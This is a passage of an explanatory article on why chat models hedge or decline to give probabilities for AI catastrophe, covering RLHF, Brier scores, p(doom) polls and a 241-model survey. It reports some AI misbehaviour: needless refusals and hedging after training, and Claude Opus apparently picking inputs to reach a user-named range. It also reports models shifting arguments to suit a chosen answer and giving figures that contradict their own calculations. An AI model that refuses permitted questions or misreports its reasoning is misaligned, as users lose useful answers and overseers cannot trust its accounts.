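# Chat models' reluctance to give numerical probabilities for AI milestones and catastrophe

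## What it means to ask a chat model for a probability

Chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language. People ask them about the future of AI, including when machines will match human experts and whether AI will one day kill everyone. A human forecaster would normally answer with a probability. Since 2023, users and researchers have recorded chat models replying that nobody can predict the future, declining to name a figure, or naming one near 50 percent when the evidence pointed elsewhere. The behaviour has changed since then. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 241 models nearly always gave a number when told to, with a median of 10 percent.

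### Assistants and forecasters

A developer first trains a language model to guess the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of writing, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then produced web text about Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

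That further training is called post-training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample requests, and the base model learned to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then produced new answers, the reward model graded them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make highly graded answers more likely. The result is an assistant model, which is a language model trained for helpful conversation, with no instruction to act as a forecaster.

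This training optimizes for answers that people prefer to read. A contractor who compares two answers about the year 2100 has no outcome to check them against and can judge only how sensible each one sounds, and caution often sounds sensible. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's faults. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its models could become too cautious after RLHF, refusing harmless requests or hedging excessively, and that such faults can arise when the instructions to human raters are underspecified.

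Lambert counts hedging, needless refusals and the stock phrase "As an AI language model..." among the signs of over-optimization in early chat models. Training had kept raising the reward model's scores after they stopped tracking what users wanted. But he warns against blaming RLHF alone. Refusals can also come from the developer's choice of training data and guidelines, the system prompt (standing instructions from the chatbot's operator), or any separate safety filters. Refusals have become less prominent as developers have narrowed the range of harms they guard against, so a refusal from 2023 is poor evidence about a model from 2026.

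The same assistant can become a prompted forecaster if its instructions tell it to answer as one. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) opened each chat with GPT-4 by telling it that it was "a superforecaster that has a strong track record of accurate forecasts". Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The prompt also asked for probabilities from 0 to 100 percent, reasons on both sides, and base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. It included the words "even though you cannot know the answer", acknowledging in advance the point that models usually make in a disclaimer. GPT-4 consistently gave explicit probabilities in response.

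A trained forecaster has different weights (the learned numbers inside the model), not just different instructions, because developers train it further on forecasting questions. If they already have the outcomes, they can reward the model based on what happened instead of a rater's taste, much as they reward a model for a mathematical answer that a program can check. Old news works for this because every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data stop. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025 with a cutoff of September 30, 2024. Researchers could look up events from the ten months between those dates, which a model without web access could only forecast.

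### Four replies to one question

Suppose that someone asks: "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" Here are four invented replies.

- Disclaimer followed by a number (invented): "Nobody can predict this with any certainty, and experts disagree. If I had to pick a figure, I would say about 7 percent."
- Refusal (invented): "I can't put a probability on that. I can go through the main arguments on each side if that would help."
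- Unreadable answer (invented), where the request was for a number between 0 and 1 in a labelled field: "probability: one in twenty or so".
- Mid-range number (invented): "Around 45 percent. There is a great deal of uncertainty in both directions."

Only the refusal contains no estimate. The disclaimer is similar in tone, so a researcher who searches replies for phrases like "can't predict" may count both as refusals, even though the reply with the disclaimer includes a usable forecast of 7 percent.

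A person reads the unreadable answer as about 5 percent, but a program that accepts only numbers discards it because it is in words. The count of unreadable answers therefore depends partly on which formats the program accepts. Kauk sent 3,330 requests for replies in JSON, a standard format for labelled data. Apart from technical failures, 36 replies had no usable JSON and 4 had missing or invalid values. Kauk accepted another 419 replies in which the JSON sat inside other text. A program that rejected those would have lost about an eighth of the valid answers. The 36 replies without usable JSON could also include refusals in plain prose, which someone would have to read the replies to identify.

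The mid-range number is harder to judge because it is a real answer. It is a hedged forecast if it lies closer to 50 percent than the evidence warrants, and many forecasts gathering near 50 percent are called midpoint clustering. One reply cannot establish either. A mid-range number is also an alarming answer to this particular question, even if it sounds even-handed. The median was 5 percent among the AI researchers whose survey answers Kauk used for comparison, so a model that says 45 percent gives a far more alarming forecast than most of them did.

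The wording of the question also matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey those answers come from, used three versions. The first was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, with no end date. The second added a limit of 100 years. The third was about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control advanced AI systems. These are different events, and a catastrophe within 100 years cannot be more likely than the same catastrophe at any time, so two models that answer different versions with 5 and 10 percent may not disagree.

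### Scoring a probability

The usual grade for a probability is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast as a fraction and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average this over many questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and lower is better.

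A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25. This requires no knowledge, so Schoenegger and Park treat 0.25 as the baseline for a forecaster with no information.

Now take a kind of event that happens 10 percent of the time. A forecaster who says 10 percent scores 0.81 on the one occasion in ten when it happens and 0.01 on the other nine, for an average of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The same sum for other forecasts gives this:

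| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average when 10% of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |

There is a general formula behind the last column. If events of a kind happen with frequency p and the forecaster always says f, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

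The term p(1 − p) comes from chance and does not depend on f. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for stating something other than the true frequency, and it is zero only when f equals p. A forecaster who wants a good average score therefore has an incentive to state the probability they believe.

For someone who fears a single bad miss more than a poor average, 50 percent is the safest forecast. Its penalty is never more than 0.25, while every other forecast risks a larger one, and 1 percent risks 0.98. But when evidence exists, 50 percent does worse on average. In the example, its average penalty is 0.25, where 0.09 was available. The evidence does not have to be very good. If p is the true frequency, a forecast of 10 percent has an average penalty of 0.01 + 0.8p, which stays below 0.25 as long as p is under 30 percent. A forecaster who says 10 percent could therefore underestimate the frequency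 by nearly a factor of three and still do better than one who says 50 percent.

The bottom row shows that answering 1 percent when the risk of a catastrophe is 10 percent worsens the Brier score by only 0.008 on average, because the score is not very sensitive at the ends of the scale. But a tenfold error matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Calibration and sharpness describe a whole set of forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster says 80 percent, the event happens about 80 percent of the time. Sharpness is how far the forecasts are from 50 percent.

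A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being sharp. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance of heads on each of ten coin tosses, and five come up heads. The calibration is perfect, the sharpness is zero and the score is 0.25. With a fair coin, nobody has grounds for a different forecast. Now suppose the ten questions are elections with opinion polls, and the incumbent wins five. Someone who ignores the polls and says 50 percent every time is still perfectly calibrated. Someone who reads them might say 80 percent for five of the incumbents, four of whom win, and 20 percent for the other five, one of whom wins. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but every forecast is 30 percentage points from 50 percent, and the average score falls to 0.16. Calibration alone therefore does not distinguish someone who has studied the elections from someone who treats them all as coin tosses.

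A sharper forecast is not necessarily better. Saying 100 percent for heads on each of the ten tosses gives a score of 0.5, twice as bad as the score for saying 50 percent. Extremizing, which uses a formula to move forecasts away from 50 percent, carries the same risk. It helps only if the original forecasts were too close to 50 percent.

OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to answers with how often those answers were right. The two generally matched for the base model, but the match was significantly worse after post-training. This result is only suggestive for percentages that an assistant writes out about future events, because the test used the model's internal probabilities on questions with known answers.

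### P(doom) and the forecasts nobody can score

P(doom) is a person's or model's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online group interested in probability and AI risk, and reached newspapers in 2023. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Estimates vary even more. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 percent, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 percent.

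People are reluctant to give these numbers too. In March 2023 a television interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, whether one could put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, laughed, and added only that it was "not inconceivable". He has since given a figure of 10 to 20 percent, which CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* presents as the risk that AI eventually takes control from people, a different event from extinction. According to Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he first said the probability was very likely between 1 and 99 percent, and called the narrower range a "wild guess". Axios reports that he later told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild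 guess and passing on a gut feeling.

Hinton gives a number with a disclaimer. His answer isn't evasive, because it tells the listener roughly where he stands and how little basis he has for the figure. A chat model that did the same would be giving a fair answer. If it gave only the disclaimer, the listener couldn't tell whether it meant 1 percent or 60.

No score can show in time to be useful whether 10 to 20 percent is a good forecast. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can resolve as "no" only in 2100, and if it resolves as "yes", no one will be alive to score it. Without an end date, as in the question Kauk used, it can never resolve as "no". If humanity survives past 2100, a forecast of 10 percent would score 0.01 and a forecast of 1 percent would score 0.0001, but both forecasters expected survival, so that one outcome cannot show which of them had the risk right. Because extinction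 can happen at most once, there cannot be the many similar events needed to check calibration.

Forecasts about AI milestones can often be scored. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park asked GPT-4, among other questions, whether a non-proprietary language model would rank in the top five of a public leaderboard on September 30 of that year. The question had a date and a test that anyone could apply, and the forecast was scored within three months. A question about "human-level AI" by some year can have a date but no agreed test, in which case people who disagree about the forecast end up arguing over whether the milestone has been reached.

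## Chatbots asked in conversation whether AI will kill everyone

People ask chatbots whether AI will kill everyone, even though nobody can check the accuracy of such a forecast in time for the result to be useful. Chatbots respond differently when asked how AI could cause human extinction than when asked how likely it is.

### Asking how it would happen

In September 2026 the news site Business Insider sent the same request to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (2026), Business Insider asked how AI might cause human extinction and told the chatbots to rank the scenarios by likelihood. For each scenario they had to explain how the danger could arise, which failures would turn it into a catastrophe, why experts find some scenarios more credible than others, and what precautions would help.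 Business Insider also stressed that these were highly uncertain forecasts, not established conclusions. A Greek report, Madata.GR's *Τι απάντησαν τα chatbots για το τέλος του ανθρώπινου πολιτισμού* (2026), describes the question as being about the end of human civilization, which some people could survive.

All four chatbots gave the lowest ranking to robots that set out to exterminate people, as in the *Terminator* films. They treated human misuse of AI, for example to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, as the more pressing danger. Gemini named loss of human control as the most likely AI catastrophe. 凤凰网 quotes no probability from any of them, though it summarizes the answers and may have left one out.

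The chatbots were willing to rank the scenarios by likelihood, but a ranking doesn't show how likely each one is. The order could be the same whether the top scenario has a 30 percent chance or a one-in-a-million chance. ChatGPT came closest to an overall estimate when it wrote that there was no consensus that AI-caused extinction is highly probable or inevitable. That is a claim about expert opinion, which someone could accept whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 40 percent. Business Insider had also included the disclaimer in its question, which may partly explain the cautious tone of the answers.

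In October, the science writer Julian Cribb (2026) printed a much longer answer from ChatGPT in *How AI thinks it might end humans*. ChatGPT described five routes to extinction, including engineered diseases and autonomous warfare. It called extinction "a possible future risk, not an inevitable outcome", the disease scenario "highly uncertain, not an established consequence of AI", and gradual loss of control "a debated long-term risk, not a demonstrated trajectory". With each caveat, ChatGPT denied that the outcome was certain, which hardly anyone believes, but did not say whether it was likely.

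The section of ChatGPT's answer headed "How likely is AI to make humans extinct?" begins "Nobody knows." ChatGPT wrote that there was no reliable scientific consensus that AI will cause extinction, "nor is there a sound basis for claiming the risk is zero". It added that extinction, the collapse of civilization, and loss of human control have "different probabilities", but gave none of them. The answer rules out only 0 and 100 percent, as did Geoffrey Hinton's first reply to his television interviewer in 2023.

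Cribb does not print his prompts, so it is unclear whether he asked about likelihood or ChatGPT supplied that heading. If he asked, "Nobody knows" comes close to a refusal. Otherwise, ChatGPT raised the question unprompted and left it unanswered. Cribb remarked that ChatGPT's responses were "the kind of answers you might get from an AI corporation" rather than from an individual scientist. In his own comments he added a figure of 10 percent within ten years, which he attributes to former Anthropic employees.

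In this answer, the chatbot also said "experts disagree" instead of giving a number. They do disagree, but an assistant could tell readers far more, without endorsing any figure, by reporting how far apart the estimates are, from the survey median of 5 percent to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent.

In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, a Chicago Sun-Times column, Neil Steinberg asked Gemini a blunter question: "people are worried you're going to kill us all. How exactly would that work?" Gemini listed four kinds of risk that it credited to researchers and theorists. The only percentage in the passages he quotes is the "100% certainty" with which an imagined AI pursues its goal. This is a fair answer, because someone who asks how a disaster could happen doesn't necessarily expect the odds. Neither Steinberg nor Business Insider asked for a probability, so their exercises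 are evidence that assistants seldom volunteer one here, but they don't show whether assistants are reluctant to give one when asked.

### Asking for a number in 2024

Direct requests had already produced numbers two years earlier. In March 2024 a user asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for its best guess at the probability that a future artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would harm humanity if people did not radically change their priorities. Claude Sonnet answered 30 to 50 percent. Another user gave the same prompt to Claude Opus, a larger model, and got 30 to 40 percent. A second attempt gave the same range with different reasons, and a third began with the same range before it broke off. The answers gave the figure first and included disclaimers about how speculative it was.

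"Harm humanity" covers a great deal more than extinction, so these figures are not estimates that everyone dies. They are also less well founded than their steadiness suggests. The second user asked Claude Opus to calculate a precise number between 30 and 40 percent. It multiplied an 80 percent chance that someone builds a superintelligence, a 60 percent chance of harm if precautions are insufficient, and a 70 percent chance that they are insufficient:

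0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336

When the user asked whether these inputs were "vibes based", Claude Opus agreed that they partly were. It raised the first to 95 percent and lowered the last to 60:

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.342

The two changes almost cancelled each other out. The user had named the target range in advance, and Claude Opus appears to have chosen inputs to reach that range.

The first user repeated the Claude Sonnet conversation in a new session and could not get any estimate, although the model had given a number the first time. Anyone who published only one of those conversations could have used it to show that Claude answers such questions or that it refuses to, depending on which one they chose.

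### The same model at 10 percent and at 26 to 50 percent

Kauk tested 241 models and found that they rarely refuse when the instructions require a number. The wording can still affect which number they give. Opper, a company that sells access to language models, hosts an "AI Roundtable" where several models answer the same question and give reasons. Two of its 2026 polls, *Chance AI ends humanity* and *What is your p(doom)*, had four models in common.

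The first question was just "Chance AI ends humanity". The second was about the probability that superintelligent AI will cause "either human extinction or permanent human disempowerment". Disempowerment here meant people losing control of their future and becoming to the AI "what pet cats are to humans".

| | Chance AI ends humanity | What is your p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 0, 3, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 99% | Under 1, 1–10, 11–25, 26–50, 51–75, 76–90, 91–99 or over 99% |
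| Format | Debate among six models | Single answers from five models |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 26–50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25%, then 10% | 26–50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 1–10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10% | 1–10% |

These are one-off answers from a few models on a vendor's website, so they can only illustrate the problem. But they show how two honest reports of "what Claude thinks" could differ by a factor of three or more.

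Part of the gap could be legitimate. The p(doom) question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a probability as extinction alone. Claude could believe that extinction has a 10 percent chance and disempowerment without extinction another 20, for a total of 30. It explained its choice of 10 percent by stressing that killing every human is much harder than causing a catastrophe, which fits this reading. But in the p(doom) poll, it never said how much of its 26 to 50 percent was for extinction.

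The answer menus explain less of the difference between Claude's two answers. The first menu had no option between 10 and 25 percent, so a model with an estimate of 15 percent had to round. If Claude picked the nearest option, its answer of 10 percent could reflect any estimate between 6.5 and 17.5 percent. In the other poll it chose a band that begins at 26 percent, so rounding still leaves a gap of at least 8.5 percentage points. The second menu also had a band of 11 to 25 percent, which no model used.

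A menu can also suggest what a reasonable answer looks like. The 10 percent option is third of eight in the first list, and the 26–50 percent band is fourth of eight in the second. A respondent that avoided the ends of a list would choose about those options whatever it believed. The two polls can't confirm this effect because Opper shows only a single run of each. Testing it would require asking each question with each menu many times.

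Claude wrote that it was "maintaining" its vote after reading the other arguments, so the debate format doesn't explain its answer. Kimi K2.5 did change its answer because of the debate, moving from 25 to 10 percent and crediting Claude's point that extinction is a high bar. Gemini and Grok stayed at or below 10 percent in both polls, so the broader event and the different answer options had no visible effect on them.

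Claude's reasons are more troubling than the gap itself because the burden of proof changed sides between the two polls, falling each time on whoever disagreed with the option Claude had picked. In the p(doom) poll, it wrote that putting the risk below 25 percent "requires more confidence in our ability to solve alignment than is warranted". Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend. In the debate, it wrote that moving up to 25 percent "requires strong evidence that the alignment problem is *likely* unsolvable".

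The agreement on 10 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the six models in the debate referred to expert surveys with medians of 5 to 10 percent, and most cited them in support of their vote. But the AI Impacts survey that some of them named covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The models thus used a figure for a broader event, and several then argued against going higher because the debate question covered only extinction. Opper's automatic summary wrongly reports that all the models agreed on 10 percent, although GLM 5 had stayed at 25.

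The question in another debate on the site was based on the premise that AI robots would kill all humans. Opper records Claude Opus 4.6 as choosing the option "For ever". Claude objected to the premise and argued that humanity would survive indefinitely. Read literally, this is a forecast of zero risk, although the same model elsewhere chose 10 percent and 26 to 50 percent. More likely, Claude chose it because no other option let it reject the premise.

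### Removing the menu

Fifty models answered an open-ended poll on the site about "catastrophic/existential/suffering risks" from advanced AI. The models were told to build a mathematical model from first principles, without using any expert's estimate as an input or adjusting the result afterwards. Opper reports a median of 21 percent. GPT-5.5 pro answered 1 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 answered 64 percent. The median is about twice the figure that won the debate, but the poll covered a much broader set of outcomes, so it is unclear whether the ban on using expert estimates made a difference.

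GLM 5's forecasts are the hardest to reconcile by pointing to differences in definition. In the debate, it gave extinction a probability of 25 percent. Here it gave a broader set of disasters 4 percent, by multiplying four guesses (0.70 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50). This second forecast covered only the next 50 years, which could account for some of the drop. For the time limit to account for all of it, most of the danger would have to come after 2075.

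Several of the calculations do not support the answers attached to them. Trinity Large Thinking worked out 10.6 percent and then reported 7, citing uncertainty, despite the instruction to leave the result alone. Grok 4 worked out 7.8 percent and reported 12 after adding an allowance for unforeseen scenarios. GPT-5.5 pro made the largest error. It assumed that the yearly danger grows with the computing power used for AI, and wrote the chance of catastrophe within T years as

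1 − exp(−h·C·a·e·(exp(rT) − 1)/r)

Here h is the danger per unit of computing power, C is the starting amount of computing power, a is the chance that alignment fails, e is the chance that such a failure ends in catastrophe, and r is the yearly growth rate. The inputs were h = 10⁻⁹, C = 10⁶, a = 0.05, e = 0.20, r = 0.30 and T = 30. GPT-5.5 pro put the quantity inside the outer exponential at about 0.01, which gives a 1 percent risk. The correct value is 0.27, which gives 24 percent.

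So the model that gave the lowest of these answers should have reported one above the median. Asking for a derivation at least produces something a reader can check, unlike the answer "nobody knows". But the derivation doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the number.

### Severe conditions and anxious patients

Single conversations can't show how often assistants withhold numbers or what makes them do it. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) counted how often chatbots withheld them in a medical study, *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*. In March 2025, they sent 800 simulated patient questions to each of four chatbots, asking what ten probability words, such as "rare" and "likely", mean when they describe a medical risk. They varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious, then recorded how often a reply contained no numeric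 interpretation, which they called the abstention rate.

| Model | All questions | Severe condition | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Severity multiplied the odds of abstaining by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. A model that otherwise abstained half the time would abstain about 76 percent of the time with the first increase and 82 percent with the second. The effect varied a good deal between models. Assuming half the questions were anxious, Claude abstained on about 19 percent of the calm ones and 43 percent of the anxious ones, while Gemini hardly changed because it already abstained nearly every time. Anxious wording also made replies to patients 69 percent longer, though they were less likely to include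 a number.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the system message to tell the models to give a single probability and not abstain. The models gave very different probabilities for some words. For "possible", Grok averaged 14 percent, ChatGPT 25, Claude 26 and Gemini 56, while people in earlier studies averaged 43. ChatGPT called extinction "possible" when Cribb asked about it, which gives a reader very little information. Newer models seem to have an orderly scale for such words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares 19 models and finds that they all put the words in the same order and agree almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

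The abstention result may not apply to AI catastrophe, even though no outcome is more severe than extinction and the people who ask are often worried. Jackson and colleagues asked models to explain a word, not to forecast an event. European guidelines define "rare" as 0.01 to 0.1 percent for side effects of medicines, so a model that gave no number left out a published figure. No such reference exists for extinction, which makes reluctance easier to defend. Developers may also train models to be especially careful with medical questions, in which case abstention would depend on the subject as well as the severity. The result is a good reason to test whether frightened users get fewer numbers about AI risk than calm ones, but it doesn't establish that they do.

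*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) also looked at severity. It cites the medical result as a sign that models respond to emotional tone, although it wrongly describes the task as turning numbers into words, rather than words into numbers. In the paper's own experiment, nine models received simulated forecasts about subjects that ranged from floods and cancer to restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights. The models had to describe each forecast with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Each model was scored on how well its phrases kept to the order of the underlying numbers. Higher stakes did not consistently raise or lower that score. The score does not show whether high stakes made the phrases more cautious, which the paper suggests may happen with medical and flood forecasts.

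The two findings are compatible, because these models had no way to abstain. Severity may affect whether a model gives an estimate but have little effect on how well its wording matches the numbers once it must answer. This reading is tentative because most of the nine models were small. The two Opper polls that Claude answered so differently also offered no way to abstain. Neither menu included "nobody knows", the answer ChatGPT gave when it could reply in its own words.

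## 241 models given the same survey question on human extinction

Kauk's study also gave models no way to decline, but unlike Opper's one-off polls, it asked hundreds of models a single question repeatedly. Kauk, a psychology researcher at the University of Jena in Germany, ran it on November 6, 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many developers. After removing duplicates and products meant for other tasks, such as coding or image generation, Kauk queried 249 models and could analyze 241 of them, from 33 developers.

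The question came word for word from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. It was the general version, about extinction or severe disempowerment with no end date. Each model had to return:

- a probability between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as it needed
- a lower and an upper bound that it was 90 percent confident would contain the probability
- the most likely primary cause, chosen from four
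- an explanation of up to 150 words

The four causes were malicious use, a competitive race between companies or militaries, accidents inside organizations, and "rogue AI", meaning systems that people cannot control. Kauk shuffled their order on each call.

Asking for an interval around a probability lets a model express its uncertainty and still give an estimate, though the request is odd because no later event will reveal the "true" probability.

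Kauk used no system prompt, gave the models no web access and left the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, at their defaults. Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and Kauk ran every such setting five times, for a total of 3,330 calls. The prompt did not cast the models as forecasters, so they answered as assistants, though under a stricter format than an ordinary chat user would impose.

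### A cluster at 10 percent

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers' answers varied five times as widely around their mean as the models' did, as measured by standard deviation. Some researchers gave very high figures, which pulled their mean up to more than three times their median. The models' mean and median were almost the same.

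The models' answers cluster well below 50 percent, with about 95 percent of the models answering 15.8 percent or lower. A forecast of 10 percent would still be hedged if the evidence warranted 1 percent, and extremizing would then improve it, but nobody knows what the evidence warrants.

The comparison of spreads slightly favours the models' apparent agreement, because each model's figure is an average of up to five runs while each researcher answered once. Kauk put the reliability of a single run at 0.54. This is the share of the variation in single answers that comes from lasting differences between models and settings, with the rest being noise from one run to the next. Averaging five runs raises it to

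5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 0.85

If each model had answered only once, the standard deviation across models would be an estimated 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' 23. The averaged answers have a variance of 4.6², or about 21, and some 85 percent of that, or 18, reflects lasting differences between models. Those differences make up only 54 percent of the variance in single answers, so the total variance would be 18 / 0.54, or about 33, which gives the standard deviation of 5.8.

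The noise matters more to anyone who asks only once. By the same calculation, one model's repeated answers have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so it could answer 7 percent today and 13 percent tomorrow without anything having changed.

### The researchers in the comparison

The researchers answered in October 2023, three years before the models did. About 15 percent of those contacted took part. The organizers randomly assigned each participant one of the three wordings, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

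| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, no end date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, no end date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI (last row) gave higher numbers than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general (first row). These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

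AI Impacts, which ran the survey, argues in its *FAQ* against the common objection that people who say 5 percent really mean some tiny chance. Someone with a true estimate of 0.0001 percent who wanted a whole number, it says, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. It also reports that researchers who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median of 5 percent as everyone else, so the figure doesn't depend on worried specialists. Still, the format of a question can change the answers a lot. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts describes, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those from a standard prompt, though AI Impacts doubts that so extreme an effect would replicate.

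Researchers' estimates may vary partly because researchers hold two incompatible views of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who saw it as a tool tended to be less familiar with safety research. A median across both groups may reflect the views of few people in either.

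Human answers also vary a great deal depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a slightly altered version of the question from people attending an event at Harvard. Their mean was 50.5 percent, and their median fell in the 40–60 percent band. These are the mid-range answers that critics expect from chatbots, although the audience was self-selected and chose from bands.

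Experts' answers also depend on how fast they assume AI will advance. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel was asked in May and June 2026 how likely it is that, by 2100, there will be an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Kauk's question specified no pace of progress, so two models' answers of 10 percent could reflect quite different assumptions about it.

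### Newer, pricier and longer-thinking models

Estimates varied less among newer models. Kauk split the models at the median release date, March 5, 2026, and the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the older half and 3.4 in the newer half. The estimates changed little with release date. Each later year of release multiplied the estimated odds by 1.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.22, so the data are compatible with a small fall or a modest rise. However, newer models' upper bounds were higher.

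More expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk used price as a rough stand-in for capability and found that each tenfold increase in price multiplied the estimated odds of catastrophe by 1.29. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Between $0.03 and $16 per million input tokens, the odds roughly double, and a typical model's estimate rises from 7.0 percent to 13.2 percent.

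That is a near doubling of the estimated risk, though over a more than 500-fold range in price. Models from Chinese developers also gave higher estimates than American ones, with odds 1.25 times as high. This result is weaker than the one for price, because a joint test of all the regional differences in the estimate was not significant.

Extra reasoning barely affected the models' best guess. Kauk compared each model with itself and found that one step up the scale of reasoning effort multiplied the odds by 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.01. But the upper bound of the models' estimates was 1.5 percentage points lower without reasoning than at medium effort, and 2.7 points higher at maximum effort.

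Eighty-eight percent of answers named rogue AI as the cause, 10 percent named the competitive race, and hardly any named malicious use. This looks like a reversal from September, when the four chatbots that Business Insider questioned treated human misuse as the more pressing danger. But the wording of Kauk's question may have favoured rogue AI, because it covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and losing control of AI is already close to being disempowered by it.

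### How few refused

Of the 3,330 calls, 3,220 (96.7 percent) produced a valid answer. Another 70 failed for technical reasons, and 40 returned the malformed replies mentioned earlier (36 without usable JSON, 4 with missing or invalid values). Kauk did not count refusals separately. Excluding the technical failures, at most 40 of 3,260 replies (1.2 percent) were refusals, which assumes that every malformed reply was one. This maximum includes any refusals in which a model followed the format but left the probability blank, because those replies would be among the 4 with missing or invalid values.

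Half of the 110 failures came from the eight models that Kauk left out of the analysis. Six of the eight never gave a valid answer, which either constant refusal or a faulty connection could explain. Even if all six always refused, they would make up only 2.4 percent of the models queried.

So models that are reluctant to give a number in conversation can still produce one. In September 2026 the German journalist Hintze, in *KI gefragt*, asked free chatbots how likely AI was to wipe out humanity this decade. ChatGPT said 5 to 10 percent, while Claude would not commit to a figure. Kauk's format required a number, but it also removed much of the reason to withhold one, since a model could express its doubts in the interval and the explanation. Someone who wants an estimate from a chatbot could likewise ask for a number, a range and a short justification, with room for a disclaimer.

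The study doesn't show that models have become less reluctant over time. Only about five of the models analyzed, roughly 2 percent, came out before June 2024. If a model refused in 2023 and another gave a number in 2026, the difference could come from the newer model, the stricter prompt, or both. Separating these effects would require sending the strict prompt to older models, or a loose conversational prompt to new ones, and counting the refusals.

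### Why the models agree

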